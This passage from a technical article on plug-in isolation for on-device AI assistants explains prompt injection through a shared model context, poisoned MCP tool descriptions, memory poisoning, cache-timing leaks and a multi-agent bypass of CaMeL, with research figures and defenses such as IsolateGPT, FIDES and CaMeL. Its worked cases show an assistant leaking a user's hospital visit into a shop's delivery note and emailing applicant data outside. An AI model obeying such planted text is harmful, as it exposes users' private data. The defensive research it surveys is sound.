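4. The server checks that the Android certificate lists an approved manager, then checks the manager's statement.
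5. The server encrypts the appointments so that only the calendar's key can decrypt them.

If the Android certificate covers only the manager and the operating system, it gives the server no information about the shop plug-in. The manager must never sign text that a plug-in has written in full, because the shop plug-in could submit a false statement about the calendar. The manager should fill in the identity fields itself and let the plug-in supply only the challenge and a public key.

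The server now has to trust the manager and the vault's kernel as well as everything beneath them. If the shop breaks that kernel, it can steal the manager's key and sign statements for any tenant. A plug-in that runs in its own machine doesn't have this weakness. The calendar company might therefore send ordinary appointments to a shared vault but require a separate machine for medical records.

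### Timing leaks

Tenants can learn about one another without reading or altering anything. If the broker searched the calendar before checking permission, a refusal might take longer when many entries matched. The shop could search for "hospital", "lawyer" and "interview" and time each refusal to guess which had many matches. Checking permission first removes this leak, but the shop might still notice when another tenant is using the processor's caches or keeping the database busy.

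Adding random delays only slows the attacker down. If the delays vary by σ and the shop takes *n* measurements, the uncertainty in its average is:

σ ÷ √*n*

If the measurements have a standard deviation of 10 milliseconds, averaging 10,000 of them reduces the uncertainty to 0.1 milliseconds, enough to detect a difference of one millisecond. Limiting how often a plug-in can call the broker makes collecting those measurements much slower. The broker could also make every reply take the same time, but then a search that needs 2 milliseconds would take as long as one that needs 50.

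A shared database can also leak information through its search results. AppSearch ranks results by relevance (Android Open Source Project, *AppSearch*), and many search engines give more weight to rare words. If the database measures rarity by counting words across all plug-ins' documents, the shop could add documents and infer from their ranking whether "chemotherapy" appears in another plug-in's documents. In 2017, Wang and colleagues demonstrated attacks of this kind on shared search indexes. Keeping separate word counts for each plug-in prevents these attacks but uses more storage.

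Running plug-ins in separate virtual machines doesn't automatically stop timing leaks, because the virtual machines still share the phone's processor. It does avoid leaks through a shared database if each plug-in has its own database.

### Malicious updates

An attacker who steals the calendar company's signing key or breaks into its build computers can release a malicious update. The update will have the right signer and a higher version number, so the manager will give it the calendar's storage key and the broker will apply the calendar's existing rules. No barrier between tenants can protect the appointments from this update, because they are the calendar's own data.

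The broker can still protect the other tenants by limiting an update to the permissions the user has already granted. If version 14 of the calendar tries to read the shop's past orders, the broker should block this until the user agrees. The vault could also delay updates for a day or two to give researchers time to spot a malicious one, but this would delay urgent security fixes too.

Secretkeeper can block an outdated plug-in that has its own machine. In a shared vault, it checks the machine's DICE chain, which may not include plug-ins that the manager loaded later. To stop the host from bringing back an old, flawed version of the calendar plug-in, the manager would have to record a minimum version for each plug-in and include that record in the hash that the host cannot roll back.

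The vault's own software also changes. Google can update AppSearch through the Play Store without releasing a new version of Android, so it can fix database flaws quickly. But a faulty or malicious update could expose data from every app the database indexes. A company that accepts only exact code hashes would have to approve each new version of the vault before its plug-in could receive data again, even if the plug-in hadn't changed.

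## How data crosses between plug-ins through the shared model

Even if the shop plug-in cannot read the calendar plug-in's memory, open its files or call its functions, the assistant still has to read data from both. It puts the user's request, her appointments and the shop's product descriptions into the model's context window, the text that the model processes at one time. Any part of that text can affect what the model does with any other part, and page tables and file permissions cannot isolate those parts from each other.

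Attackers exploit this through prompt injection. They hide instructions in data the model will read, and the model follows them as if they came from the user. The attack is called indirect when the instructions arrive in something the assistant fetched, such as an email or a product description.

### A leak and an alteration

Suppose the user began by asking what she had planned for the week, so the context already contains both the hospital visit and the party. She then asks for a present for her mother. A leak could happen like this:

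1. The agent searches the shop for presents. The search contains nothing private.
2. The shop returns a list. One description includes text, worded as a delivery requirement, that asks for the customer's other commitments that week.
3. The model treats this text as part of the task and adds the hospital visit to the delivery note.
4. The user checks the present and the price, and confirms the order.
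5. The broker allows the order because the user has confirmed it. The shop reads the note.

The shop never touched the calendar. The agent was allowed to use both plug-ins, and it copied the data across as a confused deputy.

Altering data requires even less. To sell express delivery, the shop could return text implying that the party is on Friday. The user asks when the present has to arrive, the model answers "Friday", and she pays for the faster service. The appointment is still stored as Saturday and passes every integrity check. If she had also let the agent edit her calendar, the same text might have led it to save the wrong date.

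### The shared channels

The context window is only one of the places where the two plug-ins' data can meet.

| Channel | How the shop might learn about an appointment | How the shop might distort one |
|---|---|---|
| Context window | The model copies the appointment into a call to the shop | The shop's text changes how the model interprets the appointment |
| Long-term memory | The agent saves the appointment and recalls it during a later order | The agent saves a false date from the shop's text |
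| Tool descriptions | The shop's description asks for extra details with every call | The shop's description changes what the model sends to the calendar |
| Cached computation | A fast reply reveals that the service has already processed the same text | The service wrongly reuses results that include the shop's text |
| Final answer | The answer contains a web link with the appointment in its address | The answer gives the wrong date |

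Long-term memory can prolong an attack, because a false record may remain after the user removes the plug-in. *MalTool* (2026) describes malicious tools that insert records into an agent's memory or knowledge base, which can spoil its answers to later requests.

A plug-in's tool descriptions can influence the model even if the assistant never calls that plug-in, because the model reads all the descriptions before it chooses a tool. Assistants work this way when they use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard for connecting them to tools and data. *A First Look at the Security Issues in the Model Context Protocol* (2025) shows how a malicious tool's description can make the model replace the recipient of an email with the attacker's address when it calls a legitimate email tool, even though the malicious tool never runs. All but one of the assistant apps in the study showed only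 short summaries of tool calls by default, so a user could easily miss the change.

*MCPXKIT* (2025) adds that MCP does not keep tools' contexts separate. Once one tool has subverted the model, the tools the assistant calls next may be affected too.

### How often these attacks work

In *Les Dissonances*, Li, Liao and Cui (2025) tested 66 real tools from LangChain and LlamaIndex, two popular frameworks for building agents. For each one, their software wrote malicious tools described as preparing the real tool's input or checking its output. The software then gave an agent both the real tool and a malicious one, and set the agent ordinary tasks.

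The agent called the malicious companion for 50 of the 66 tools (75%). The companion obtained the real tool's data in 48 cases and corrupted its input or output in 45. In one trial, an agent looking up Netflix's share price received Nike's instead. These figures count a tool as vulnerable if the attack worked in at least one of five attempts, so they overstate how often a single attempt succeeds. In a smaller test with ten of the vulnerable tools, companions stole data in just under half of attempts. They corrupted data in 18% of attempts when they ran before the real tool and 41% when they ran after it.

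Four existing defences made little consistent difference. One of them, a detector trained to recognise prompt injection, had almost nothing to detect because the companions returned plausible data with no instructions in it. Li, Liao and Cui expect MCP tools to have the same weakness, though they did not test any.

*MCPTox*, a 2025 benchmark, tested 20 AI models on 1,312 malicious cases based on 45 real MCP servers, the programs that offer tools to an assistant. OpenAI's o1-mini was the most vulnerable, with attacks succeeding 72.8% of the time. *MCP Security Bench (MSB)* (2025) includes attacks similar to the calendar example, such as copying a phone number from a file of personal information or changing a number in a file.

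An attacker can also automate the writing of tool descriptions. Jia, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *ContextLeak*, trained a language model to write names and descriptions for a malicious tool, rewarding the model when an agent chose the tool and passed private context to it. The attack obtained users' requests, conversation histories and lists of installed tools. It still worked when the victims differed greatly from the simulated users in training, or when their agent ran on a different model. Encrypting the agent's files doesn't prevent this leak, because the agent hands over the data.

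Newer models resist standard attacks better. In *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) ran 949 attacks against each of five models. Attacks succeeded 36.1% of the time against GPT-4.1 and 24.6% against Gemini 2.5 Pro, but only 1.5% against Claude Fable 5 and never against GPT-5.5. The researchers warn that this doesn't make GPT-5.5 immune, because attackers who adapt to their target have had some success against every leading model in a large test.

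Only 2.1% of attacks worked on Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, the smallest of the five models, but it also completed just 27.8% of ordinary tasks, so it may have been too weak to carry out the attacker's instructions. If so, a phone's model could become easier to attack as it gets better at ordinary tasks.

### IsolateGPT

One response is to stop putting different plug-ins' data in the same context. Wu, Roesner and colleagues (2024), in *IsolateGPT*, a paper for the NDSS 2025 security conference, give every app its own model instance and memory inside a separate process, called a spoke. A central hub starts the spokes and carries all messages between them. If the shop needs the date of the party, this happens:

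1. The hub's planner, which is a language model, decides that the request needs the shop and may also need the calendar.
2. The hub starts the shop's spoke. It passes on the request and any saved data that the shop needs, with the user's permission.
3. The shop's spoke asks the hub for a calendar function. The hub replies with the format that requests and answers must follow.
4. The spoke sends a request in that format. The hub shows it to the user, with a warning if it doesn't match the original plan.
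5. If she agrees, the hub forwards the request to the calendar's spoke. The answer comes back the same way and also needs her permission.

Ordinary code passes the messages, so text in a message cannot change where it is sent. The shop's model receives information about the hospital visit only if the user approves a message that contains it. When a task such as comparing two taxi fares needs several apps that have no reason to exchange data, a spoke with no app in it combines their answers.

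Wu and colleagues ran 1,598 attacks, including 544 that they added to an existing benchmark to cover theft from the assistant's own memory. Against a version without isolation, 20.2% succeeded. Against IsolateGPT, 7.6% reached a permission request, each of which carried a warning. If users approved half of these requests anyway, about 3.8% of the attacks could succeed. The tests did not measure how real people respond.

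The IsolateGPT paper also describes four detailed cases of failures that its system prevented. Without isolation, a taxi app added $10 to a rival's fare, and a malicious email made the assistant send out a private document from cloud storage. A travel app received details of the user's heart surgery that she had given to a health app, although nobody was attacking her. Instructions from a fiction-writing app led the assistant to answer a question about symptoms partly with a story.

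On standard tests, IsolateGPT completed tasks as accurately as the version without isolation. Its overhead was under 30% for about three-quarters of requests, but much higher for requests that needed several apps.

| Type of request | Average time without isolation | Average time with IsolateGPT |
|---|---|---|
| No app | 19.5 seconds | 21.4 seconds |
| One app | 32.0 seconds | 39.2 seconds |
| Several apps | 30.3 seconds | 65.3 seconds |
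| Several apps that exchange data | 24.7 seconds | 49.3 seconds |

These times don't include how long users would take to decide on permissions, because the test software granted every permission automatically. The researchers also started each spoke from scratch, which made IsolateGPT look slower than it would be in regular use. Both versions used GPT-4 over the internet, so the tests don't show how IsolateGPT would perform on a phone. IsolateGPT cost 1.85 times as much to run as the other version.

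### Attacks on the hub

IsolateGPT does not try to stop attacks that stay within one app, so an email could still take over the email app's own model. The hub also has a weakness. Its planner reads every app's description and another of its models reads the apps' answers, so the hub has a shared context of its own.

*ACE* (Li, Mallick and colleagues, 2025) demonstrated three attacks that exploit this, using two taxi apps. In the first, one app's answer made the hub stop before it had called the other app. In the second, an app's answer made the hub report a higher fare for its rival. In the third, an app's description made the planner leave out the rival. A shop could use the same methods against a competitor without communicating with it directly.

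ACE, the proposed alternative, plans from the user's request alone, before any model sees which apps are installed. The plan refers to imaginary apps, such as "find a present". A second stage then matches each imaginary app to installed ones. It considers each match separately, so one app's description cannot rule out another app. ACE also checks where data will go before it runs the plan. It blocked every attack in a standard benchmark, but it handles only single requests, not conversations.

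### Labels and how they combine

Information-flow control lets data from different plug-ins be combined, but labels each piece with its source and who may receive it. Trusted code checks these labels before each call, without having to detect attacks or interpret the text.

Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, use labels with two parts. The first records whether the data is trusted. The second lists who may read it. In the example, the labels might be:

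| Data | Trusted? | Permitted readers |
|---|---|---|
| User's request | Yes | User, calendar, shop |
| Hospital visit | Yes | User, calendar |
| Party | Yes | User, calendar |
| Product description | No | User, calendar, shop |

This assumes that the user typed in both appointments herself. An invitation from somebody else would be untrusted.

When the model produces new text, the system cannot tell which parts of the context influenced it, so it combines all their labels. The result is trusted only if every input was trusted, and its readers are those that all the inputs have in common:

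readers(*x* combined with *y*) = readers(*x*) ∩ readers(*y*)

A delivery note that the model writes after reading the hospital visit and the product description is therefore untrusted, and only the user and the calendar may read it. Before the agent sends the note, the code makes two checks:

- *Trusted action*: did the decision to make this call depend only on trusted data? No, because the model had read the product description.
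- *Permitted flow*: may every recipient read this data? No, because the shop is not on the list.

The note fails both checks, so the code blocks the call.

A legitimate order can also be blocked, because the delivery date comes from the party entry, which the shop may not read. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) describes a rule that lets data out if either check passes. If the model has read only the user's request and her calendar, the rule allows the date to be sent, on the assumption that she wants this. This makes the system more useful, but it could also let the model send the hospital visit by mistake when no untrusted text is involved.

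### FIDES

The agent still has to choose a present, and reading the product list would make its context untrusted. Costa and colleagues' system, FIDES, avoids this by storing the list in a variable and giving the main model only the variable's name. The main model can call a second model, which has no access to tools, to read the list and choose an item. FIDES stores the second model's answer in another variable, and the main model puts that variable's name in the order.

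A malicious description can still influence which gift the second model picks. It cannot add the hospital visit, because the second model never received information about the visit. The rule for orders can require trusted values for the date and address while accepting an untrusted item number.

If the main model needs to see the second model's answer, FIDES can restrict that answer to yes or no, or to a short list of options. A choice from *n* options carries at most log<sub>2</sub> *n* bits, so picking one of eight presents carries at most three, too little for an attacker to write instructions. Costa and colleagues left this feature out of their tests because few of the tasks needed it.

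The researchers tested FIDES on AgentDojo, a benchmark with 97 tasks involving email, calendars, travel, banking and Slack. Against an unprotected agent, 152 attacks succeeded. With FIDES, 21 succeeded when its checks were turned off and none when they were on. However, the researchers labelled a type of data as untrusted if any attack in the benchmark used it. A phone's designers would have to assign labels without knowing where attacks will come from, and one wrong label could let an attack through.

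The protection also stopped the agent from completing many honest tasks. The table shows the percentage completed with GPT-4o as the model.

| Tasks | Unprotected | Labels and checks only | FIDES |
|---|---|---|---|
| Email, calendar and files | 75.0 | 37.0 | 59.0 |
| Travel | 70.0 | 73.0 | 41.0 |
| Banking | 98.8 | 37.5 | 52.5 |
| Slack | 93.3 | 20.0 | 47.6 |

Some of these failures came from the model misusing variables. OpenAI's o1, which reasons better, completed 68% of the travel tasks under FIDES instead of 41%. Other failures were unavoidable because many of the banking tasks asked the agent to read a file and follow its instructions, which the checks are meant to prevent.

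### CaMeL

CaMeL (Debenedetti et al., 2025) also uses two models, but the main one writes its whole plan as a short program before it sees any data. To buy the present, the program might search the calendar, search the shop, have the second model pick an item, then place the order. Data can determine which branch of the program runs, but it can't add new steps. A special interpreter runs the program, tracks where each value came from and checks rules before each call.

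According to *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025), CaMeL stops nearly all the prompt injection attacks in AgentDojo. Debenedetti and colleagues reported that it completed 77% of the benchmark's tasks, compared with 84% for an unprotected agent.

Peters-Gill and colleagues found that this protection can fail when one CaMeL agent calls another. They asked a group of three agents to send a summary of job applicants to a colleague on Slack, and hid an instruction in the applicants' database. The first two agents treated the database's contents as untrusted. But the coordinating agent put the summary into its message to the third agent, which treated the whole message as a trusted request. The third agent also emailed the applicants' details to an outside address.

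A phone would have the same problem if the calendar company supplied its own AI agent and the assistant passed that agent text from the shop. The solution is to send instructions and data separately, and to keep anything that came from a tool out of the instructions. With this change, none of the 949 attacks succeeded against any of the five models. The tests were run without CaMeL's rules about where data may go, so they show only that attackers could not add steps to the plan.

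The systems' results come from different benchmarks and models, so the table gives only a rough comparison.

| | IsolateGPT | CaMeL | FIDES |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main protection | Separate model instance for each app | Plan fixed before the agent reads any data | Labels checked before each call |
| Attack test | 1,598 attacks on GPT-4 | 949 attacks on each of five models | AgentDojo attacks on GPT-4o |
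| Successful attacks without protection | 20.2% | 12.9% on average | 152 |
| Successful attacks with protection | At most 7.6%, if users approved every request | 0.2%, or none with separate data and instructions | None |
| Effect on ordinary tasks | No loss in tests that used apps | 7 percentage points fewer on AgentDojo; 21.6 fewer on a test of industrial tasks | 16 to 46 percentage points fewer, depending on the type of task |

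CaMeL's loss on the industrial tasks was smaller with the two strongest models, at 13.4 points. The loss would probably be larger with a small model on a phone, because the model has to write a correct program without access to the data the program will handle.

### Spreading labels and tired users

Labels only become more restrictive as data combines. After an hour of reading emails, web pages and product descriptions, the assistant's context may be untrusted and have no permitted reader except the user. Almost every useful action then fails. Keeping data in variables delays this, unless the task requires the main model to read the text.

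Systems usually ask the user for approval. Costa and colleagues warn that people tire of these requests and start approving them without thinking. An attacker can exploit this by making a harmful request look routine. Kolluri and colleagues therefore measure how many approvals an agent needs. On AgentDojo, basic label checks needed up to 1.5 times fewer approvals than asking about every important action. Their own agent, Prudentia, takes the rules into account when planning and needed up to 1.9 times fewer approvals than FIDES.

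Prudentia can also prompt the user to vouch for a piece of data. If an email lists ten tasks, the user can approve the email once instead of approving ten actions. This is less tiring, but one careless approval lets an attacker's email trigger all ten actions. Approving data this way seems safer for short messages the user has just read than for long documents.

Even permitted calls can reveal secrets, because FIDES controls the data inside each call but not what an observer can infer from the choice of calls. Suppose the shop offers several delivery times and the agent rejects Thursday afternoon because of the hospital visit. The shop can now infer that the user is probably busy then, even though the agent never sent it the appointment. Each yes-or-no choice reveals at most one bit, so ten choices can distinguish up to 2<sup>10</sup> = 1,024 possibilities. Costa and colleagues chose not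 to block such leaks because that would rule out nearly every outside call after the agent had read something private. Limiting how many questions a plug-in can ask would at least slow the leak.

### One model on a small device

To run IsolateGPT's design on a phone, the shared inference service could load one copy of the weights and keep a separate context for each plug-in. Most of the extra memory would go to the key-value cache:

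cache size = 2 × layers × key-value heads × head size × tokens × bytes per number

For a model with 32 layers, 8 key-value heads, a head size of 128 and 2-byte numbers, a 4,096-token context takes about 0.54 GB of memory. Twenty plug-ins with contexts that long would need almost 11 GB, more than many phones have. The service would have to keep contexts short, or delete them between requests and reprocess the text when needed.

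All the contexts would then depend on the service to keep them apart. Huang and colleagues describe the AI runtime as the software that loads the model, manages its intermediate data and sends work to the phone's processors. A bug in the runtime could mix up the calendar's and the shop's contexts even if both plug-ins ran in separate protected virtual machines.

Caching can leak data even when the service works correctly. If two requests begin with the same text, the service can save time by reusing the results for that part. If the shop can send its own requests to the model, it could send one that begins with a guess at the calendar's text, such as a hospital's name and a date. An unusually fast reply would suggest the guess was right. The shop would have to guess everything from the start of the text, so this works best when the calendar uses a predictable format.

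In 2025, Chenchen Gu and other researchers at Stanford measured response times and found that seven online AI providers were sharing cached results between customers. A phone can prevent this kind of leak between plug-ins by reusing cached results only within one plug-in's context. Results for public text, such as the function descriptions that come with the assistant, can still be shared. The phone then has to repeat more computation, which uses more battery.

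### How platforms control calls to apps

Phone and laptop makers' controls mostly cover whether an assistant may call an app. Android's rules for AppFunctions would stop the shop app from calling the calendar, because the shop app is not an authorised assistant, but Gemini could still legitimately get an appointment from the calendar and then include it in an order.

Apple's equivalent is App Intents, which lets developers offer their apps' actions to Siri, Shortcuts and other system features. A developer can require the user to unlock the device before an action runs, or ask her to confirm it. Confirmation protects her from the leak only if the screen shows everything the shop will receive, including the delivery note.

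Microsoft announced a more detailed set of controls for MCP on Windows in May 2025. A trusted Windows program carries messages between assistants and tools, and users approve each combination of assistant and tool. Microsoft also said that tools would need signed code and could not change their definitions while running. The ban on changing definitions addresses a trick used by Li, Liao and Cui, in which a tool passes inspection with a harmless description and later downloads a malicious one. It doesn't cover the text that a tool returns, so a shop's tool with an honest description could still return a product list containing instructions for the model.
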